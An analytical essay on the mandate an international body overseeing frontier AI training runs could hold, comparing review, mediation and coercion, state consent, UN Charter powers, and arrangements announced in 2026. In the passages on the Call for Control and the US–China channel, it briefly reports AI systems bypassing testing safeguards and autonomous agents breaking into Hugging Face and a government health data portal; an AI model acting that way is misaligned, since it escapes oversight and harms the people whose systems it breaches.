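# What powers an international body overseeing frontier AI should have: review, mediation and state consent

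## What a mandate is, and how review, mediation and coercion differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer, which may be a company or a state project, creates or improves such a model through a very large computation called a training run. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed international bodies that would review training runs, set rules for them or, in the most far-reaching proposals, stop them.

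The argument for acting internationally starts from harm that crosses borders. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out that people in one country can use a model from another, and that misuse and accidents also have effects abroad, so a government with good rules may still fail to protect its own population. They had in mind models that help design dangerous chemicals or write malicious software, and accidents in high-stakes systems. They also pointed to rivalry, since a state that expects large strategic gains from AI has a motive to regulate its developers lightly. Neither point settles how much an international body should be able to do, because a shared danger is as much a reason to exchange information as to inspect data centres.

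An international body's mandate is the set of tasks, powers and limits that its founding text gives it. Proposed bodies with the same name can have different mandates. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, includes two proposals for an International AI Organisation. Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed a forum for discussion and standard-setting that would begin with non-binding instruments. Trager and others proposed an organisation that certifies whether a jurisdiction meets international standards of oversight, with trade barriers against jurisdictions that fail. Five questions help identify what a mandate contains.

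- What triggers the body? It might act on the size of a training run, on a worrying test result, on a complaint, or only when a party asks.
- What may it see? Access can run from a developer's own declarations to the model itself and the building that houses the computers.
- What may it conclude? A finding of fact, a recommendation and an order are different things.
- What follows if a party refuses to take part, to open its doors or to accept the outcome?
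- Who decides each of these matters, and by what vote?

The answers can vary independently, as conciliation under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties shows. In conciliation, a commission examines a dispute and issues a report. According to the United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992), a descriptive guide for governments, one state's request is enough to start the case. Conciliation commissions in general may hear the parties and call witnesses, but they visit a site only if the parties consent. Under the Vienna Convention, each side appoints two conciliators, and those four choose a chair. A state cannot stop the case by declining to appoint anyone, because the UN Secretary-General fills the empty seats after sixty days. The procedure is therefore compulsory, but the report is only a recommendation, so neither "binding" nor "voluntary"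 describes the arrangement well.

### A ladder of powers

The lightest power is to collect information. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research, drawing on some 14,000 papers for one recent assessment, and leaves policy to governments. Setting standards goes a step further. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes food-safety standards that are internationally recognised but not enforceable in themselves. States can still put pressure on each other to meet standards. Ho and colleagues note that states bar flights from jurisdictions without certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) from their airspace, so ICAO itself needs no power to punish.

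A third party provides good offices when it helps get disputants to talk without proposing terms, as Switzerland offered to do in the conflict between France and Algeria in 1960–62. A mediator may also propose terms, which bind only those who accept them. In January 1979, for example, Chile and Argentina agreed to have Cardinal Antonio Samoré mediate their dispute over the Beagle Channel.

The line between good offices and mediation is clearer in theory than in practice. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 treated them as largely interchangeable. According to UNU-CPR's *Good Offices, Mediation and Convening Authority* (2024), a practice guide from the United Nations University, there is no single recognised definition of good offices, and some writers use the term for anything from a well-timed telephone call to a full mediation. In the West New Guinea dispute of 1962, a "moderator" set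 out to help draft an agenda for formal talks but came to think that the informal talks would have to produce the agreement itself. A founding text that gives an AI body a good offices role should therefore state whether its envoy may propose a draft agreement.

Conciliation is more formal. Norway and Iceland set up a conciliation commission in 1981 over Jan Mayen, an Arctic island. Under the usual rules, such a commission investigates the facts and suggests a settlement that the parties may reject. Binding decisions come from arbitrators, whom the parties choose for the case, or from a standing court such as the International Court of Justice, whose judgments cannot be appealed. Enforcement is the strongest power, and the clearest example is the UN Security Council's power to order countries to interrupt trade with a state.

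States do not always try the weaker powers before the stronger ones. Chile and Argentina turned to the cardinal for mediation when they already had a binding arbitral award, from 1977. Their dispute was about how to implement it.

A review of frontier AI examines a training run or a model and ends in a finding. It belongs to the lower part of the ladder. The closest practice in diplomacy is enquiry, which establishes disputed facts. A finding may embarrass a developer or a government, but by itself it doesn't change anyone's obligations. Mediation doesn't require a finding, because two states might agree to delay a training run while still disagreeing about whether the model would be dangerous. Coercion is pressure meant to deprive a party of its free choice on a matter that it has the right to decide. A binding award is not coercion in this sense if the state agreed beforehand to accept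 it. Whether a trade barrier is coercion is harder to determine and depends on the legal rule of non-intervention.

### Where consent comes in

A state can give or withhold consent when it joins an arrangement, when a case begins and when the result arrives. Powers such as review, mediation and coercion differ in which of these choices they leave to the state.

| Power | Joining | Starting a case | Accepting the result |
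|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting information | States choose to take part | No case against a party | Nothing to accept |
| Setting standards | States choose to take part | No case against a party | Each state decides, unless a treaty obliges it |
| Good offices | No special treaty necessary | Every party must agree | Every party must agree |
| Mediation | No special treaty necessary | Every party must agree, also to the mediator | Every party must agree |
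| Conciliation | Treaty or one-off agreement | Every party must agree; under some newer treaties one party's request is enough | Every party must agree, with rare exceptions |
| Binding decision | Treaty or one-off agreement | Every party must agree, sometimes years in advance | No further consent |
| Security Council enforcement | Membership of the United Nations | No consent | No consent |

The stronger powers require states to consent earlier. A state that signs up to binding decisions agrees before it knows what the disputes will be. That is a lot to ask in a field where, as Ho and colleagues remarked, last year's frontier models are already outdated and widely available. Governments are likely to read such a clause more carefully than one that lets them reject the outcome.

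A UN Secretary-General quoted in the United Nations handbook argued for leaving the choice until late. He said persuasion is stronger than constraint when it succeeds, since "it makes the persuaded party an ally of the solution". But a party may refuse to be persuaded, or even to take part. In 1961 the General Assembly decided to establish a conciliation commission for the Congo, and its president appointed the members, but the Congolese government never called on them.

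Treaty drafters have answered this difficulty with partial measures. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea obliges states to submit to conciliation in certain disputes, and the proceedings go ahead even if one of them stays away. A 1975 convention on states' missions to international organisations lets one party declare that it will follow a conciliation commission's recommendations whether or not the other does. Under the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the parties must consider the commission's award in good faith. The 1981 treaty founding the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, by contrast, makes the conciliators' recommendations final and binding. For an AI body, the intermediate designs may be the most useful, because a government that can still reject a report gives up little by letting the commission write it.

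### Article 33, and Chapters VI and VII of the UN Charter

Article 1 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) lists two ways of keeping the peace, collective measures against threats and the peaceful settlement of disputes. Chapter VI covers settlement, and Chapter VII covers measures against threats.

Article 33 opens *Chapter VI* of the United Nations Charter. It applies to any dispute that is likely to endanger international peace and security if it continues. The parties must first seek a solution, but they can choose the method, whether negotiation, enquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration, judicial settlement, regional arrangements or "other peaceful means of their own choice". The list doesn't mention good offices, but the General Assembly included them among the other peaceful means in its 1982 Manila Declaration. The declaration also addresses a concern that governments might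 have about an AI body, by stating that freely agreeing to a settlement procedure, even for disputes that have not yet arisen, is compatible with the sovereign equality of states.

The Security Council's powers under Chapter VI are mostly powers to advise. It may investigate whether a dispute endangers peace, call on the parties to settle it, and recommend a procedure. If the parties fail to settle a dispute that does endanger peace, they must refer it to the Council, which may then recommend terms of settlement, though the parties can decline them.

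The United Nations' *Chapter VII* allows the Security Council to go beyond recommendations. The Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then decide on measures without armed force, including interrupting economic relations and communications. If it considers those inadequate, it may turn to blockade or other military action. Member states carry out these decisions, and the target's consent is not needed beyond its original acceptance of the Charter.

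A new body overseeing frontier AI would not have the Security Council's Chapter VII powers. Its founding treaty could authorize it to investigate and recommend, much as the Council does under Chapter VI, but only the Council could order sanctions or force under the Charter. The Charter's procedures are also designed for states, while many AI developers are companies. A dispute over a company's training run would come before the Council only if a state, or the UN itself, treated it as a matter of international peace.

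### How the early proposals sorted the functions

Two surveys from around 2023, during the first wave of interest in an international AI body, show which powers researchers were then considering. One, by Ho and colleagues, lists eight functions. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power.

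They grouped these functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, as the IPCC does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include ICAO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology, somewhat as the vaccine alliance Gavi does for immunisation. An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and computing power, as the physics laboratory CERN does.

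Only the Governance Organization comes close to reviewing anyone. Ho and colleagues described several kinds of monitoring it could do, from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to checking whether jurisdictions have adopted good rules, to inspecting large data centres. They expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on, because states would fear both secret cheating by others and the loss of their own secrets to inspectors. They listed rivalry between states under geopolitical risk, and the remedies they matched to it most firmly were monitoring compliance and controlling inputs. None of the eight functions covers a disagreement between two members over what the monitors have found.

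The Institute's review is broader. It covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building;
- political consensus-building and norm-setting;
- coordination of policy and regulation;
- enforcement of standards or restrictions;
- stabilisation and emergency response;
- international joint research;
- distribution of benefits or access.

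It has much the same gap. Mediation is not one of its seven models. Courts and bodies for settling disputes between states appear only in a supplementary list of institutions that people rarely propose for AI, and that list doesn't include mediation either.

*International AI Institutions* records some exceptions, most of them proposals for stronger powers. Nemitz pointed to the institutions of the Law of the Sea Convention, including an international court. Gutierrez proposed an arbitration board where both member states and private developers could contest an alert about a dangerous system, giving companies the standing they lack under the Charter's procedures. Nindler wanted an enforcement agency backed, in extreme cases, by the Security Council's Chapter VII powers. Bremmer and Suleyman came closest to mediation, but the third party they imagined would police guardrails between the United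 States and China as well as propose them, while a mediator only proposes.

The silence about mediation is weaker evidence against it than it may seem, and neither work contains an argument that mediation over frontier AI would fail. The Institute's review covers proposals for new institutions, and a survey of that kind would tend to miss mediation because states usually arrange it ad hoc. For example, a cardinal mediated in the Beagle Channel case, and the World Bank mediated between India and Pakistan over the waters of the Indus.

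## What international bodies and dialogues may do about frontier AI in 2026

By early December 2026, governments had set up two UN bodies, a dialogue between the United States and China, and a network of testing institutes for frontier AI, and had issued a series of joint declarations. The case for a new body rests partly on the claim that none of these arrangements has the authority to inspect a training run, mediate a dispute over one, or halt one. That is correct, but the UN Security Council could act under its existing powers, and states need no special institution for mediation.

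### The United Nations bodies

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) traces the dialogue to resolution A/RES/79/325, which followed a commitment member states made in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

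The UN's AI science panel has forty members from all five UN regions, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It publishes reports that governments can use, but it doesn't set rules or enforce standards, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). According to the panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, the companies that build AI systems still run many of the safety assessments themselves. The panel also estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel can warn that reliable control methods lag behind what AI agents can do, as it did in July, but it won't advise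 on a particular training run, and its role gives it no right to a developer's unpublished results.

The dialogue is open to all 193 UN member states. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 national delegations and more than 3,000 people attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They discussed the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Given those priorities, governments are unlikely to agree on inspections in this forum, at least for now.

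The dialogue may also be short-lived. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the General Assembly had given the panel three years but the dialogue only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped to get both created as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments cannot review the two bodies, and perhaps give them "more teeth", until 2027 or 2028. He added that any member state may introduce a new resolution in the Assembly at any time. The Assembly could create another body this way, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so it could not oblige a state to open its data centres.

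The Security Council has much stronger powers. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed its members at a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The briefing did not change the Council's Charter powers to investigate, recommend and give orders, which could already cover a training run that it considered a danger to international peace. But most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which are permanent members and could each veto an order to halt a run. It is therefore hard to imagine the Council using this power against either country.

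### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Council met, leaders of twenty states and the European Commission made three requests in a joint appeal initiated by Norway and Finland. The appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

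- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and see to it that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should start from the mechanisms they already have and look into founding an international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and call states together once a model crosses a capability threshold.

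The last request outlines a mandate. Verification means checking that a party does what it has declared or promised, and a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, found by testing, at which a rule applies. But the wording is loose enough that an institution could "enable" verification by sending inspectors, or merely by publishing test methods for national authorities to use. After the institution convened the states, they would still have to decide what to do, and the signatories did not propose any power for that stage.

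The institution might also learn of a danger late. Nobody knows a model has crossed a capability threshold until it is tested, and the tests that the signatories ask of companies come before deployment, usually after the main training run is over. If governments want the institution to act during training, its founding text will have to require earlier tests or use a different trigger.

The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye, but not the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom or Japan. By late November thirty-two states and the Commission had signed, according to a count by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Signing commits a government to little, since the UN members among the signatories agreed only to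 "explore" an institution, so the growing list is better evidence of interest in such a body than of willingness to accept its inspectors.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China chose to deal with each other directly. After the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in late September, the White House announced a communication channel for serious incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Citing the White House fact sheet, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would next meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

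Specialists interviewed by VOA suggested what these missing details might be. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

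In these examples the model has already acted. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, came closer to covering training by distinguishing deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. On her reading, an alarming event during a training run could count as an incident. Even then, the other government would receive only a warning, with no right to examine the model or ask for a pause.

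Shortly before a further summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they were still establishing the incident channel. His reported remarks do not make clear whether the exchange due by November had taken place.

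Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) carried both accounts. They are compatible, but only the American one contains a specific undertaking.

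The leaders exchanged views on AI before the end of November, but neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentions a working session of the dialogue. The financial news site BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. That report is weaker evidence, since the site gave no text for the guardrails and Bessent did not use the phrase. As of early December, it is safest to treat the dialogue as agreed and its first formal session as unconfirmed. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

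The agreement on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI and places no limit on training. The rivalry over training continued that same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. If he is right, the incident channel will remain a way to exchange warnings for some time. The channel also has no place for a third party, so the two governments would have to change it or go outside it if they wanted a mediator.

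### The Paris Call

On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, AI executives and researchers, some in Paris and many by video. They produced a declaration, the Paris Call, that developers signed alongside governments. The developers' signatures matter for an international body because companies own most of what it would review.

The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch government's copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Two weeks later Macron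 counted eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States didn't sign, although Bessent took part in the meeting, and that China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. The Call therefore covers two leading American developers but not their government.

The signatories made commitments on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. They promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results. They focused particularly on loss of control over a model and on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

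The Paris Call recognises that networks such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government bodies that test AI, can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible across regions. Comparable methods would help a review body, since two governments that test the same model differently will argue about the tests before they discuss the danger. But the Paris Call gives the network no access to models, which depends on what each national body can obtain in its own country.

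In the United States that access is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues describe Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, under which developers may give the federal government access to a model for up to thirty days before its release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the only stated purpose of the thirty days is to decide which models the framework covers. Separately, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before deployment. A network that pools such national work has no more access to a training run than its members have.

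On responsibility, the developers promised to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models and to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators. They promised this support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices, which gives a company several defensible grounds for refusing. The declaration leaves both safety standards and oversight to "competent national authorities", so it creates no international supervisor.

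In the one clause that does cover training, developers committed to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control, including during training". The Call for Control has no similar clause. The signatories did not say who decides when to use the mechanism, or on what evidence. As written, the clause requires a company to be able to stop a run but gives nobody outside the company the power to order it. The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. Without them, an outsider would struggle to show that a developer should have stopped.

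Still, an international body could build on the clause. A recommendation to pause is of little use if the developer cannot pause safely, and these developers have now said publicly that they will be able to. A founding text could add a trigger and a duty to respond to the body's findings, while leaving the developers in control of the means of pausing.

The official copies differ on whether verification is among the urgent matters on which the participants agreed. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The Dutch copy contains the commitments in full but has no procedure for verifying anything. Governments and companies also agreed to strengthen the reporting of serious incidents, and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its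 scope could be, which falls well short of deciding to create one.

### The Bridgetown summit

The United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted them to develop it within a year, with independent and credible oversight. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, he called on them to "begin discussions". The two accounts are compatible if the talks start soon and end within the year, but a government could satisfy the second request without finishing a text.

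The framework would be milder than the phrase "independent oversight" suggests. Gill said before the summit that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that it would give countries a structure for building their own safety infrastructure. Guterres said in his opening address that he was not proposing a one-size-fits-all model, according to a summary by the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). He spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents, and he wanted countries to get better at testing AI in their own local conditions. These measures would help national regulators, but they leave open who would do the overseeing and whether the overseers could examine a model against its developer's wishes. The Call for Control describes its institution vaguely, but it does name a function and a point at which the institution would act.

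The summit brought the main powers no closer to a commitment. Gill had said that a senior diplomat would represent the United States and that he expected Chinese experts to attend, but that no negotiated outcome was planned and military uses of AI were off the agenda. The closing document was a political appeal from the hosts, and the Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing. The newspaper also cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recalled that neither country had supported earlier central initiatives on AI safety. Guterres allowed a year for the proposal but leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry it through most of that year.

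Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, raised a concern of smaller states when she said that governments should buy an AI system only if they can switch it off. This would protect Barbados from a product it uses, but would not affect the training run abroad that produced it. Macron proposed a broader condition in a video message, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they get access to markets. This could influence how companies train their systems, because they want to sell them. It would also be a form of pressure, and would need a legal basis that the Call does not provide.

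### Who could inspect, mediate over or halt a training run

Of the three powers, existing arrangements come closest to inspection. Governments and independent evaluators already examine frontier models, mostly before release and with the developer's agreement. The European Union can go further within its own market. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them. It may also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it if it refuses. These are substantial powers for a body of twenty-seven states, but they rest on EU law and on companies' wish to do business in Europe, and they don't allow the Commission to stop a training run in California or Shanghai.

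The claim is least convincing on mediation. None of the arrangements names a mediator or sets out a procedure, but no text from 2026 prevents two governments that disagree about a training run from asking the UN Secretary-General, Switzerland or anyone else they trust to mediate. A standing mandate would save them from having to find a mediator during a crisis, and could settle confidentiality and technical help in advance. That is a good reason to create a mandate, but a more modest one than the claim that nobody may mediate.

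The power to halt a run is almost entirely national. Nighat Dad, whom Stokel-Walker introduced as a former member of the UN panel, said that only a few AI companies and their host governments can apply the brakes. The Security Council also has this power on paper, but any other international body would need new consent, above all from the United States and China, which together have about 90% of the large-scale computing power that the UN panel counted. Those two governments have so far accepted a channel for warnings. China is also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization, and twenty-nine states had signed the founding agreement by the summer.

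The table sets out the powers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Inspect a training run | Mediate | Halt a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | No; it assesses evidence | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | No | No; governments discuss AI in general | No |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government bodies that test AI | No; members compare methods | No | No |
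| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | May investigate a dispute | May recommend terms | May order states to act, after finding a threat to peace |
| Call for Control | 32 states and the European Commission | No; signatories suggest an institution to "enable verification" | No; the institution would convene states | No |
| US–China dialogue and channel | The two governments | No; they expect to share testing practices | No third party | No |
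| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | Only with the developer's support | No | Only the developer, through its own mechanism |
| Bridgetown appeal | The UN and Barbados as hosts; formal supporters not yet known | No; Guterres asks for independent oversight | No | No |

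## How state consent and non-interference limit the body

An international body for frontier AI would face its hardest legal questions in a country that has not accepted its powers. Suppose a company there starts a training run that other governments consider dangerous, and the host government replies that the run is an internal affair. It may be appealing to non-interference, the political principle that outsiders stay out of a state's internal affairs, which governments use against almost any unwelcome attention, including criticism. Or it may be appealing to non-intervention, a narrower rule of international law that forbids coercing a state on matters it may decide freely. An outsider can violate the political principle without breaking the legal rule, so the body could lawfully do many things the host government would resent.

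### The Charter and the Friendly Relations Declaration

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. In law, Barbados and the United States have the same right to run their own affairs, and neither may give the other orders. An international body can therefore bind a state only with that state's consent.

Under Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, the UN may not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and members don't have to submit such matters to settlement under the Charter. Neither rule prevents enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so the Security Council could act against a training run even if the host state considered it a domestic matter.

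These rules would apply directly to an AI body that the UN created as one of its organs, but not to a separate organisation with its own treaty. The members of such an organisation would still have to respect non-intervention as customary law, which comes from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

Lawyers have long disagreed about what "intervene" means in Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. Hersch Lauterpacht, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, took it to mean dictatorial interference, which would leave the UN free to study a state's policies and make recommendations about them. Critics object that the UN can hardly dictate anything outside Chapter VII, so the ban would forbid almost nothing. UN practice has mostly matched Lauterpacht's reading. The General Assembly debated and condemned apartheid for decades, although South Africa maintained that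 its racial laws were a domestic matter.

The Friendly Relations Declaration of 24 October 1970, the first of the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970), describes in more detail the duties that states owe each other. Under the Declaration, "No State or group of States" may intervene in the internal or external affairs of another. Because the rule covers groups, states that create an AI body by treaty gain no authority over a state that does not sign. The Declaration also prohibits economic and political measures that coerce a state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights.

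Other parts of the Declaration support international oversight. Under it, states have a duty to cooperate in maintaining peace and security, whatever their political systems. It also contains the rule on accepting settlement procedures in advance, which the Assembly later repeated in the Manila Declaration.

A General Assembly resolution of this kind doesn't bind states by itself. Its legal weight comes mainly from the International Court of Justice, which treated it as evidence of customary law when Nicaragua sued the United States.

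### The test in *Nicaragua v. United States*

In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. It also laid mines near Nicaraguan ports and attacked oil installations. The International Court of Justice ruled on these acts in 1986, and lawyers still use the test for non-intervention from its judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*.

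An act breaks the rule only if it meets both parts of the test. First, it must concern a matter that each state may decide freely. The Court's examples were a state's foreign policy and the way it organises its politics, economy, society and culture. Second, the outsider must use coercion to influence the state's choice.

The Court found that US support for the contras was a clear breach of the principle of non-intervention. It was enough that the United States meant to coerce the Nicaraguan government, so the Court didn't need to decide whether the United States wanted to overthrow it. The judges considered even the mere supply of funds to the contras an act of intervention, although not a use of force.

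The United States had complained that Nicaragua was building up excessive armed forces. The Court answered that the only rules that limit a sovereign state's level of armaments are those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. If states have kept that freedom for weapons, it is hard to see how a general limit on computing power could bind a state that never agreed to one.

Nicaragua also complained about economic pressure. The United States had stopped aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and imposed a trade embargo on 1 May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these steps were lawful in themselves but argued that together they systematically violated the customary rule of non-intervention. The International Court of Justice declined, in a single sentence, to regard them as a breach of that rule.

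The embargo was unlawful for a different reason. It violated the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, which either country could end with one year's written notice. The United States gave notice and banned Nicaraguan ships on the same day. The judges explained that a state may end trade relations when it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it. The cut in the sugar quota, however, did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose.

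The Court also said that it was defining only the aspects of non-intervention relevant to the dispute, which was mostly about armed rebels. The judgment is therefore a better guide to extreme cases than to pressure over technology, where coercion may mean refusing to sell something.

### When a matter stops being internal

Whether the host state may decide freely about a training run depends on what it has promised and on how far international law has developed. The leading authority is a 1923 advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Melbourne Law School's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)* summarises the case.

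In November 1921 France and the local authorities in its protectorates of Tunis and Morocco issued decrees on nationality. The decrees gave French nationality to many people who were born there and had a parent born there, including some whom Britain regarded as British subjects. France refused Britain's request for arbitration, and Britain turned to the League of Nations. France relied on a clause in the League's Covenant that barred the Council from making recommendations on matters that international law left solely to one state. The two governments agreed to ask the court whether the clause applied.

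The judges called the limits of domestic jurisdiction "an essentially relative question" that depends on the development of international relations. They considered nationality in principle a matter for each state, but said that a state's obligations to others can restrict its freedom even there. Britain relied on treaties with Morocco from 1856 and Tunis from 1875, which France said had lapsed. The court didn't decide who was right. It held that, because the answer depended on international law, the dispute was not solely within France's domestic jurisdiction.

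An AI treaty would have a similar effect. A state that had promised to report training runs of a certain size could still deny that a particular run was large enough, but it could not credibly claim that the question was a purely domestic matter. However, the judges noted in the 1923 opinion that merely bringing a dispute before the League did not make it international.

Commentators cited by Melbourne Law School disagree about how much anything other than treaties can restrict a state. Robert Sloane argued that customary limits on nationality law exist even if their content is hard to define. Laura van Waas considers nationality to have been an entirely domestic matter at the time of the case, but thinks the law has changed a great deal since. On either view, a subject can gradually stop being reserved to states through many treaties and changes in practice. AI training is at an early stage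 of that process, if it has begun at all.

The promise has to be legally binding. In 1979 Nicaragua's new leaders told the Organization of American States (OAS) that they would respect human rights, and they planned free elections. The US Congress later accused them of breaking their word. The International Court of Justice found that a state may bind itself even on how it holds elections, but that these leaders had made a political pledge without legal force. The Paris Call and the Call for Control are political declarations too. Signing them makes it awkward for a government to call frontier AI a purely internal affair, but the government probably keeps legal control over every training decision.

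The judges added that, even if the pledge had been binding, Nicaragua had made it to the OAS, which alone could monitor it. The United States could not appoint itself to do so, and certainly not with methods that the OAS could not use. An AI treaty could be more attractive to weaker states if members made their promises to the body rather than to each other, because a powerful member would find it harder to present its own pressure as enforcement of the treaty.

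### The duty to prevent harm abroad

States have a duty to prevent activities on their territory from causing harm in other countries. This duty, first applied to air pollution, is the strongest legal argument against treating AI training as an internal affair.

In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury in another state, at least where there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the company's conduct and set rules for the smelter's future operation. It had this power over a private plant because both governments had agreed to the arbitration.

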